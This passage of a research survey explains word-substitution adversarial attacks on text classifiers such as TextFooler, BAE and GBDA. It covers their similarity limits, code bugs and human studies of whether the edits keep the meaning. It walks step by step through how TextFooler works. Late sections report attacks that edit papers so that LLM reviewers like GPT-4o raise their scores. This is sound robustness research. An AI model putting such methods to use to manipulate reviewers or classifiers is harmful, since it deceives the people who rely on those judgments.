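Take the review "The soup was bland and the waiter seemed bored", and suppose that a classifier rates it as negative with 90% confidence. (The example uses made-up numbers throughout.)

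TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see how far the confidence falls. Without "bland" it falls to 55%, so "bland" gets an importance score of 0.35. Without "bored" it falls to 72%, for a score of 0.18. "Soup", "waiter" and "seemed" all score below 0.05. If deleting a word flips the label, its score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label, which ranks the word higher. The attack skips stop words and starts with "bland".

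It then looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of counter-fitted embeddings and keeps those whose cosine similarity with "bland" is above 0.7. Tagging software removes any that are a different part of speech. The attack puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to check that the sentence is still similar enough. The paper calls this last limit a preset threshold and gives no number, so the example uses 0.8. Here are six of the 50 candidates:

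| Candidate | Cosine with "bland" | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasteless | 0.86 | adjective | 0.94 | 84% | passes |
| insipid | 0.83 | adjective | 0.92 | 66% | passes |
| blandness | 0.79 | noun | | | fails on part of speech |
| dull | 0.75 | adjective | 0.88 | 79% | passes |
| beige | 0.71 | adjective | 0.77 | | fails on sentence similarity |
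| mild | 0.58 | adjective | | | fails on word similarity |

None of the three words that pass brings the confidence below 50%, so none flips the label. In that case, TextFooler keeps the word that lowers the confidence most, "insipid", even though "tasteless" is closer in meaning.

The attack then repeats the process for "bored", and this time two candidates flip the label. "Weary" lowers the confidence to 38% and "uninterested" lowers it to 46%. When several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original review, which here is "uninterested". The attack stops with "The soup was insipid and the waiter seemed uninterested", which is still a complaint and has two of its nine words changed (22%).

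If no candidate for a word lowers the confidence, the attack leaves that word unchanged. It never revises an earlier swap, and it fails if it runs out of words to try.

The published algorithm checks each candidate sentence against the latest version of the text, so the small changes described earlier can add up. It uses the original text only to choose among candidates that flip the label.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

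Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 20 words |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 215 words |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 43 words |

That is about 3 words in an MR sentence, 13 in an IMDB review and 9 in a news item. The attack success rate was between 85% and 87% on all three datasets.

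Much of the drop in accuracy came from choosing the right words to attack. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random, but kept the same filters and changed the same share of words, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News.

The sentence check made less difference. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy after the attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The check did stop some bad swaps. In one film review, it blocked a change from "very expressive" to "very diction", which the part-of-speech filter should have caught, and the attack used "very affective" instead.

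The texts' average similarity score also barely changed on SNLI, from 0.45 with the check to 0.44 without it. Jin and colleagues suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 tokens. The code offers a simpler explanation. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who kept most of TextFooler's settings for their own attack, BAE, told TextAttack's developers that they lowered the limit to 0.1, which accepts almost anything, for texts shorter than the 15-word window. The SNLI sentences that TextFooler edits average eight words, so the normal limit can have applied to few of them, and it wouldn't have applied to the nine-word soup review either.

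Some errors got through all the filters. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", using a synonym for the wrong sense of "show". Jin and colleagues also warn about swaps that matter only for some tasks. For example, "a kid is running" follows from the premise "a kid with red hat is running", but no longer does if "kid" is replaced with "girl". In a film review, the same swap would probably be harmless. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mixture of original and edited texts, the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

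### Two differences between the paper and the code

Comments in TextAttack's version of TextFooler point out that the released code doesn't match the paper in two places.

The minimum similarity between words is 0.7 in the paper but 0.5 in the code. The lower minimum increases the largest allowed angle between two word vectors from 46 to 60 degrees. In the soup example, it would allow "mild", even though "the soup was mild" barely expresses a complaint.

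The other is the formula for comparing sentences. TextFooler was meant to use angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, with a minimum of 0.5. That would allow any angle up to 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0. The code leaves out the division by π, so the condition becomes

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, or θ ≤ 0.5 radians.

Half a radian is 28.6 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, so the mistake made the check far stricter than the intended formula. TextAttack uses the correct formula and reproduces the code's behaviour by setting the minimum to 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841.

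BAE's original code builds on TextFooler's and has the same error. The BAE paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.8, which would allow an angle of up to 36.9 degrees. Because the code omits π, its limit of 0.8 allows only 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. To correct for this, the TextAttack library's version of BAE converts the limit to the equivalent angular similarity, 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, but then applies that number as a cosine, which allows 20.6 degrees.

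### What a reported similarity of 0.57 means

The missing π also affects how to read TextFooler's results. Jin and colleagues report that the edited AG News items had an average similarity of 0.57 to the originals, and they describe the measure as cosine similarity. If the program that filtered the sentences also produced the reported scores, the number means something else:

| Formula behind the 0.57 | Angle | Cosine |
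|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 55° | 0.57 |
| Angular similarity, 1 − θ/π | 77° | 0.22 |
| The code's formula, 1 − θ | 25° | 0.91 |

The averaging formula from the section on sentence encoders helps to decide between these two readings. It estimates the cosine between two texts as 1 − k(1 − c)/n, where k of the n words have changed and c is the cosine between each new word and the one it replaced. TextFooler changed 22% of the words on AG News, so even unrelated replacements (c = 0) would leave a cosine of 0.78. If the reported 0.57 is a cosine, the replacements would have to point in almost the opposite direction to the original words. If it comes from the code's formula, the cosine is 0.91 and c is about 0.59, as expected for an attack with a minimum of 0.5. For MR and IMDB, c comes out at a plausible 0.64 and 0.84 if the scores come from the code's formula, but below −1, which is impossible,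 if they are cosines.

A later test by Garg and Ramakrishnan provides some outside evidence too. They ran TextFooler against their own BERT classifier on MR and measured an average similarity of 0.902, while Jin and colleagues had reported 0.65. Under the code's formula, 0.65 corresponds to a cosine of 0.94 or a true angular similarity of 0.89, so the two results would be close. They needn't match exactly, since the attack was less successful in the later test and left BERT with 30.7% accuracy.

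The reported scores therefore almost certainly use 1 − θ, the same scale as the code's limit of 0.5. (Converting an average score this way is only approximate, because the angle varies from text to text.) The AG News average of 0.57 is just above the limit. The SNLI average of 0.45 is below it, which makes sense if most SNLI sentences were too short for the check.

### How the limits affect one another

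The averaging formula also shows how a limit on words and a limit on sentences work together. If the whole text must have a cosine of at least e with the original, then 1 − k(1 − c)/n ≥ e, and solving for the number of changed words gives

k ≤ n(1 − e)/(1 − c).

If sentence similarity must be at least 0.98, an attack can change 20% of the words when each replacement has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original word, but only 4% when each has a similarity of 0.5. This allows 40 close replacements or 8 distant ones in a 200-word review, and 4 close replacements or no distant ones in a 20-word sentence.

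The minimum for words sets the lowest possible c, so it determines when the sentence check starts to matter. TextFooler's code requires a cosine of at least 0.5 for words and 0.88 for whole texts, so the sentence check can't reject anything until the attack has changed more than 24% of the words. A cosine minimum of 0.5 for the sentence would never reject anything, as explained earlier, and neither would the intended formula, with its limit of 90 degrees. By this estimate, TextFooler's sentence check could reject a text only because of the coding mistake.

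In practice, TextFooler uses a looser check, comparing a 15-word window with the latest version of the text. Even an unrelated replacement leaves the window's similarity at 0.93, as calculated earlier, well above the 0.88 threshold, so the model predicts that no single swap would fail. Some did fail in the experiments, because a real encoder is more sensitive to some words than to others, but the prediction fits the small effect that Jin and colleagues saw when they removed the check.

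BAE's stricter sentence limit rules out more swaps. The 11.5 degrees in its code correspond to a cosine of 0.98, so a swap in a 15-word window passes only if 1 − (1 − c)/15 ≥ 0.98, which means c, the cosine between the old and new word vectors, must be at least 0.7. The sentence check therefore acts like a limit on word vectors, although BAE doesn't set one directly.

A cap on the number of changed words can also make a sentence check redundant. The shared limits for comparing defences, described earlier, allow changes to 10% of the words in an IMDB review and require a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. In the averaging model, changing 10% of the words can't take the cosine below 0.90, so any change within the cap also passes the similarity check.

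Insertions pass a sentence-similarity limit more easily than replacements. Adding an unrelated word to a text of n words keeps all the original words, so the cosine in the averaging model is √(n/(n + 1)). For a 15-word text that is 0.97, compared with 0.93 for replacing a word, so the limit allows roughly twice as many insertions as replacements.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found the same tendency with the real encoder. Against BERT on MR, the texts had an average similarity of 0.958 when BAE could only insert words and 0.871 when it could only replace them. Letting the attack do both at the same position also gave higher scores than replacement alone, but people identified the original sentiment in those texts 1 to 5 percentage points less often on the three datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as a sign that USE scores are a poor guide to whether a text has kept its meaning.

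### The limits in six attacks

| Attack | Source of new words | Limit on each word | Limit on the number of words | Limit on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Cosine of 0.7 (0.5 in the code), same part of speech | None | USE, 15-word window |
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Distance of 0.5, best 4 under a language model | 20% on IMDB, 25% on SNLI | None |
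| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT predictions with the word left in | No known antonyms on sentiment tasks | 40% for most datasets | USE on the full text, after the attack |
| BAE | 50 BERT predictions for a blank | Same part of speech, for replacements only | None | USE of 0.8, 15-word window |
| CLARE | Language-model predictions for a blank | Minimum probability | One edit per position | USE of 0.7, 15-word window |
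| A2T | Nearest counter-fitted vectors | Minimum similarity, same part of speech | A maximum share | Small BERT model trained on similarity |

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues is the only one of the six without a sentence encoder.

BERT-Attack's 40% cap comes from an author's emails to TextAttack's developers. The author called the setting trivial because most attacks need only a few changes. The author explained that the cap was there to avoid wasting queries on very difficult texts, so it was not meant to preserve meaning.

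The emails also show that BERT-Attack applied its USE limit only after it had generated all its adversarial texts. When TextFooler's check rejects a word during the search, the attack can try another one. A filter at the end rejects the whole text, so a successful attack is counted as a failure. The minimum similarity also varied by dataset, from 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and from 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, and a minimum of 0 rejects almost nothing.

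TextAttack's developers objected that a real attacker couldn't work out the right limit from the training data, so they fixed it at 0.2 for every dataset and moved the check into the search. In the averaging model this check is also redundant, because changing at most 40% of the words can't bring the cosine below 0.6.

TextAttack's version of CLARE also sets looser limits than the paper on how probable a new word must be. The paper requires a probability of at least 0.005, but TextAttack accepts replacements at 0.0005 and sets no minimum for insertions. It keeps 0.005 only for merging two words into one.

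Memory and computing time also influence which limits an attack uses. Yoo and Qi designed A2T to produce training examples in bulk, and found USE too demanding because it can use 9 gigabytes of graphics card memory. The small BERT model they used instead needs less than a tenth of that. A2T also ranks all the words in a text with a single calculation inside the target model, while TextFooler queries the model once per word. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T about 1 hour 40 minutes, compared with 4 hours 48 minutes for TextFooler. Giving TextFooler the faster ranking cut its time to 2 hours 26 minutes, so the ranking accounts for most of the difference.

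Differences in limits can reverse a comparison between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate on IMDB than the genetic attack (99.7% against 97.0%) and changed about a third as many words. Under identical limits, however, the genetic attack's search method succeeds more often than TextFooler's.

### Penalties instead of filters

All these attacks use limits as filters, which a text either passes or fails. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made closeness part of the score that the attack tries to improve. The two approaches look like this, where ℓ measures how far the model is from making the desired error and ρ measures how different the texts are:

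- Filter: make ℓ(x′) as small as possible, subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- Penalty: make ℓ(x′) + λρ(x, x′) as small as possible.

The weight λ sets how heavily the score penalizes a difference in meaning. Suppose text A differs from the original by 0.05 but hasn't quite fooled the model, so ℓ = 2, while text B differs by 0.08 and has fooled it completely, so ℓ = 0. With λ = 20, A scores 2 + 1 = 3 and B scores 1.6, so the attack chooses B. With λ = 100, A scores 7 and B scores 8, so it chooses A. A filter with a maximum difference of 0.06 would reject B regardless of how well it fooled the model.

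The GBDA attack uses two penalties, one for similarity and one for fluency. The similarity penalty is 1 minus the BERTScore recall, which compares the original and altered texts token by token. The fluency penalty is higher for texts to which a language model assigns a lower probability. The weight was between 20 and 200 for similarity and 1 for fluency.

Penalties suit GBDA because it makes gradual changes. It gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, starting with most of the probability on the original token. It then uses the target model's gradients to adjust these probabilities a little at a time, much as an attack on an image adjusts pixels. After 100 rounds, it draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the model.

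GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, with average USE cosine similarities of 0.82 and 0.92. TextFooler left BERT's accuracy above 12% on both datasets, but it had no access to BERT's internals. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of GBDA without that access, which developed its texts on GPT-2 and then tried them on BERT. This version reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69.

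The GBDA paper compares that 0.69 with TextFooler's 0.57 and labels both as cosine similarity. If the 0.57 comes from TextFooler's faulty formula, the real cosine similarity is about 0.91, and TextFooler's texts were closer to the originals than GBDA's.

A penalty also sets no minimum similarity for any individual text. GBDA can accept a large change of meaning if the change does enough to fool the model, and Guo and colleagues didn't filter the results afterwards. In one news item, talks about Turkey joining the European Union became talks with Barcelona, and the model's label changed from world news to business. In an MNLI example, "There is no assigned value" for the maximum pesticide concentration in water became "There is varying assigned value". The model's label changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", which may well be right because the edit had removed the "no".

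An attack can use both methods. GBDA draws many texts from its final probabilities, so it could discard those below a minimum similarity before trying the rest on the model. Guo and colleagues mention this option but don't use it.

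## Where must the limits be set for people to agree that the meaning is kept?

A similarity limit protects the meaning only if readers agree that the texts it allows mean the same as the originals. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves the meaning, the grammar and the labels people give. Morris and colleagues checked this with surveys, then used further surveys to work out how much tighter the limits needed to be.

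The study used 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. The examples came from TextFooler's attacks on BERT and from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on an older neural network. Ten online workers judged each example, with the original and edited texts side by side and the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

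The wording of the question put to raters matters a lot. The site where Morris and colleagues recruited their workers offers a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are. People tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word gives them different meanings, so that form makes attacks that swap single words look better at keeping the meaning than they are.

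Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average rating of 4, the point at which people "agree" that the meaning is kept. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. This is a little surprising, because the genetic attack has the stricter limit on word vectors (a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75, against 0.5 in TextFooler's code). Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because of its sentence encoder. But TextFooler also checks parts of speech, which the genetic attack doesn't, and this may explain some of the difference.

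In another test, workers saw original and edited MR sentences in random order and tried to identify which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the edited sentences and 19% of the originals.

### From ratings to limits

To find a limit for single words, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and averaged the answers in each group. Based on these averages, they chose a minimum similarity of 0.9.

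They then kept the word limit at 0.9 and ran the attack with minimums of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the whole text. Ten people rated each of 100 examples per setting, using the same question as in the first survey. At 0.98, the average answer was "agree".

The 0.98 limit applies to one encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, and not to the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which TextFooler uses. It's also an average, and people still disagreed about many individual texts. Even at 0.98, only 5.6 of the ten judges on average gave the most common answer for an example, compared with 5.1 in the first survey.

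Morris and colleagues built these two limits into a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, and added the LanguageTool grammar checker. They kept the search method the same. The table compares the two versions' attacks on BERT.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |
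| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The meaning ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp stayed slightly below the proposed minimum. The grammar figures are zero by construction, and some bad swaps still pass both the checker and the high minimums. With the new texts, workers' accuracy at telling edited MR sentences from originals fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, which is still somewhat better than guessing.

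TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of ten randomly chosen MR reviews, while TFAdjusted, which has tighter limits, fooled it on one. In one of TextFooler's successes, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would agree with the new label. In the only review that both attacks flipped, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed the phrase to "clever traits".

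Some of the remaining successful attacks look like real errors by the model. In one, TFAdjusted changed "skip the film" to "skip the films", which flipped BERT's label.

### The word limit does most of the work

Morris and colleagues also removed each limit in turn and ran the attack again. These are the success rates:

| Limits in use | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
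| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| No sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| No word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

Without the word limit, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than the original TextFooler had (87.1% against 85.0%), although every text still had to score 0.98 under the sentence encoder. This is probably partly because the reviews are long. By the averaging formula from the section on sentence encoders, a 215-word review can have four words replaced with completely unrelated ones and still score at least 0.98, and it can have more replaced if the new words are somewhat related to the originals.

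Removing the sentence limit nearly tripled TFAdjusted's success rate on MR, although the same formula predicts that this limit should hardly matter once the word limit is in place. Under the formula, the two limits together would allow changes to 20% of the words, and TFAdjusted changed only 11.1%. The real encoder must therefore reject many swaps that the formula would pass.

The grammar checker barely affected the success rate. Its main effect was on how the texts read.

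### Looser limits can pass for a better attack

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. The advantage could have come from TextFooler's looser limits or from its greedy search, which replaces one word at a time.

Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 MR sentences under identical limits. With TextFooler's limits, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% and the genetic search on 95.0%. With TFAdjusted's limits, the greedy search succeeded on 10.6% and the genetic search on 12.0%. The genetic search succeeded more often both times, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser limits.

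The size of the two effects is more telling than the ranking. Changing the search method moved the success rate by 1 to 4 points, and changing the limits moved it by more than 80. A researcher who introduces a new search method and slightly looser limits in the same paper could easily report a large improvement that owes nothing to the search. (The genetic search also has a cost. It needed more than 4,400 queries per text under the strict limits, against 27 for the greedy search.)

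*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) draws a different conclusion from similarly small differences. It describes a search guided by estimated gradients that had worked well against image classifiers but, on text, barely improved on simple rules that try a word's nearest neighbours. The paper attributes this to target models that break too easily and limits that are too strict, which together leave little room for a cleverer search to improve the results. This is a fair complaint when studying search methods, but it doesn't justify loosening the limits when testing whether a model makes mistakes, because most of the extra successes would be texts whose meaning had changed.

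Training on bad examples can also lower a model's accuracy. Starting from 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model measurably harder to attack, which contradicts an earlier result from Jin and colleagues.

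### Rating one swap at a time

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, by Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), took the criticism further. It covers the TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE attacks on BERT. Hauser and colleagues showed people single swaps within an 11-word fragment, rather than whole texts, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. They argue that people who compare two long documents with a few altered words don't look closely enough to object.

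When Hauser and colleagues asked workers about single words in a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, presumably because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note explaining the question and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs like this one.

| Attack | Average rating (1 to 7) | Swaps rated above 5, "somewhat agree" |
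|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS scored 3.83, almost as high as TextFooler, when people saw only the two words. Its rating fell by more than a point when they also saw the surrounding fragment. This drop is consistent with an attack that ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how many whole texts are valid. They count a text as valid only if every swap in it is. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, then

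share of valid texts ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler q is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has a 5.8% chance and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Most of TextFooler's texts have more than two swaps. The overall share of valid texts is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

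The formula assumes that each swap in a text is good or bad independently of the others. If good swaps tend to occur together, for example because some sentences contain many words with close synonyms, more texts would be valid than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all good or all bad, roughly a quarter of TextFooler's texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of valid texts is too high, since readers are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one alone. In either case, most of the attacks counted as successes are invalid, but the exact figure of 96% depends on an untested assumption.

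### Limits between the loose and the strict

Hauser and colleagues also object to the minimums of 0.9 and 0.98. These are the scores at which people agree on average, so they also exclude many lower-scoring swaps that people would have accepted. An attack with these limits misses some of the model's real errors.

They therefore tried settings in between, using TextFooler's search and USE. They also compared each new version of a text with the original, whereas TextFooler compares it with the previous version.

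| Minimum for words | Minimum for the text | Text compared with | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The second and third rows have the same minimums, so the drop in success rate on AG News from 85% to 25% came from measuring similarity from the original text. That drop is larger than the one produced by all the later tightening. A paper that reports only "a minimum similarity of 0.88" leaves out the most important detail here, which is the text that similarity was measured from.

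Adding a modest limit on word similarity has a similarly large effect on attacks that never had one. When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words, success rates on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS. BAE's fell from 14.3% to 0.3%, so almost none of its successes had used a word even loosely close to the original.

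The attacks also seem to benefit from using rare words. On AG News, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly chosen neighbours swapped in, TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4%. It fell to 3.9% when they also had the model classify eight randomly altered copies of each attacked text and added up its scores. However, the attacked texts were made without querying this combined system, which a real attacker would do. The paper's title also overstates its results, since the attack still fooled an ordinary BERT on a quarter of the Yelp reviews with minimums of 0.7 and 0.9.

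### A larger survey of nine attacks

Most papers that introduced an attack had tested it on fewer than ten people, if any. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that replace words. The attacks had fooled a smaller version of BERT on film and customer reviews of up to 50 words.

Each participant first saw five edited and five unedited texts, mixed together, with no text shown in both versions. They labeled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other edited texts next to the originals and rated whether the meaning was kept, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

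Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave the original label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones. They conclude that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class. But people also disagreed with the original label on 11% of the unedited texts, so the attacks account for about 17 points of that 28%. Participants flagged 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the unedited ones as computer-altered.

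The averages hide large differences between the attacks:

| Attack | Source of new words | Original label kept | Flagged as altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA, a variant of the genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Early attack with averaged vectors (2018) | Counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
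| Faster genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| HowNet attack | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Texts edited by the four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors kept their original label about as often as unedited texts, with no statistically significant difference. Counter-fitting pushes the vectors of antonyms apart, and swapping in an antonym is the change most likely to reverse a film review's label. Texts from BAE and CLARE, which use words that a language model predicts for a gap, kept their label little more often than chance. Yet people flagged these texts less often than those from most other attacks, since a word that fits the sentence is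 hard to notice even when it reverses the meaning.

The participants were fairly good at finding the edits. In the texts they had flagged, they picked out 45% of the changed words, or 52% when they knew how many words had changed. They were much more likely to flag an edited text if they found its meaning unclear, flagging 87% of those they rated as not clear and 26% of those they rated as very clear.

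### How much the number of changed words matters

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with perturbation rates ranging from under 5% to 40% of the words. As the rate rose, people became more suspicious of the texts, found them less clear and thought they kept less of the original meaning. The rate had no measurable effect on whether people chose the original label or on the share of changed words they found.

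This is a problem for caps on changed words, which are supposed to protect the label. They do seem to help an edited text pass as ordinary writing, though.

Attacks also differ in the share of words they change, which makes some look better than they should. The faster genetic attack and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, while most of the TextFooler texts in the survey had changed more than that, and about a third had changed over 35%. The cap may partly explain the faster genetic attack's low rate of suspicion. TextFooler's high score for labels is more striking given how many words it changed.

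### Why TextFooler does well on labels and badly on meaning

TextFooler's texts kept their original label almost as often as unedited texts did, but Morris and colleagues found that the edited texts fell well short of preserving the meaning. Both results can hold because a review's label has only two possible values, and most changes of meaning don't switch it from one to the other. The review with "clever smithereens" still ends by calling the film "only partly satisfying", so it remains negative, even though "clever smithereens" doesn't mean the same as "clever bits".

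Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about both labels and meaning, and found the same gap. TextFooler kept 85.9% of the labels but averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for meaning, about halfway along the scale. Its meaning score was similar on the 5-point scale used by Morris and colleagues, a little past the middle.

The surveys also rank the attacks in the same order. When the two other scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, TextFooler scores 49 for meaning in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues and 41 in the one by Hauser and colleagues. PWWS scores 36 and 28, BERT-Attack 36 and 26, and BAE 23 and 14. Ranking the four attacks by how often people chose the original label gives the same order. The surveys used different texts, questions and participants, so their agreement is good evidence that some attacks damage the meaning more than others.

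The right question to ask depends on what a successful attack is meant to prove. To show that a sentiment classifier gave a wrong answer, the original label must still be right for the edited text, and a clumsy synonym doesn't matter. The texts must be equivalent if the claim is that the model treats equivalent texts differently. These two requirements would probably differ less for tasks such as SNLI, where changing "kid" to "girl" can change the correct answer, but all three surveys mainly used reviews and news items.

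### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have begun to assess the label, the meaning and the naturalness separately. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), which presents an attack that never queries its target, four people judged all three. Newer attacks still often change the label of short texts. In 2026, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the edited texts from five attacks on BERT. It chose the original label for 61% to 66% of the edited MR sentences, depending on the attack, compared with 91.5% of the unedited ones. On AG News, it did so for 73% to 87% of the edited texts, compared with 89.4% of the unedited ones.

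The older attacks also work on newer models. *Breaking the Reviewer* used TextFooler to edit research papers so that a language model reviewing them would raise its total score by at least one point. The attack succeeded for 92% of papers with GPT-4o and 85% with Llama 3.3. BERT-Attack succeeded for 89% and 71%, respectively. The study didn't apply TFAdjusted's stricter limits, which sharply cut the success rate against BERT, so many of these successes may rely on edits that people would reject.

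*Breaking the Reviewer* also tested whether 31 graduate students could spot the edits. Shown an edited paper next to a clean one, they identified the edited paper 63% of the time for TextFooler and 50% for BERT-Attack, which is no better than chance. When they knew a paper had been attacked, they found the edited paragraph 26% of the time for TextFooler, 8% for BERT-Attack and 96% for DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

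In the survey of short reviews, people flagged 64% of BERT-Attack's texts. The obvious difference is that the papers were longer. The attacks could change at most the 50 most important words in each paper, so each page contained few edits.

An example in *Breaking the Reviewer* suggests that BERT-Attack's synonyms do not always preserve the meaning, although the paper takes the low detection rates as a sign that they do. BERT-Attack changed a model's use from "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". This reverses a technical claim, but the sentence is still fluent, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect a change.

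The most recent of these studies is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). In it, people and Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to fool a classifier that separates true accounts from invented ones. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each story followed from a three-sentence summary of the original.

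Pfründer and colleagues used the ratings of the unedited stories as their standard, instead of a fixed minimum like 4 out of 5. The human rewrites fell below it, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated ones, about 24%. They didn't need to drop any of the model's rewrites. This standard accounts for the fact that raters don't give even unedited text full marks. But a three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story, so a rewrite could change many details and still follow from the summary.

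The model's rewrites succeeded in 91% of attempts to make an invented story look true, but in only 4% of attempts to make a true one look invented. People succeeded in about 52% of attempts in both directions. When whole texts are rewritten, a limit on single words no longer applies, and checking the meaning depends entirely on a survey.

Pfründer and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues, in which people and automated attacks both replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier. When the researchers required the changed texts to keep their meaning and be grammatical, the share of valid attacks fell sharply for the automated methods and less for people, leaving the two about equally effective.

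### Do the edits have to go unnoticed?

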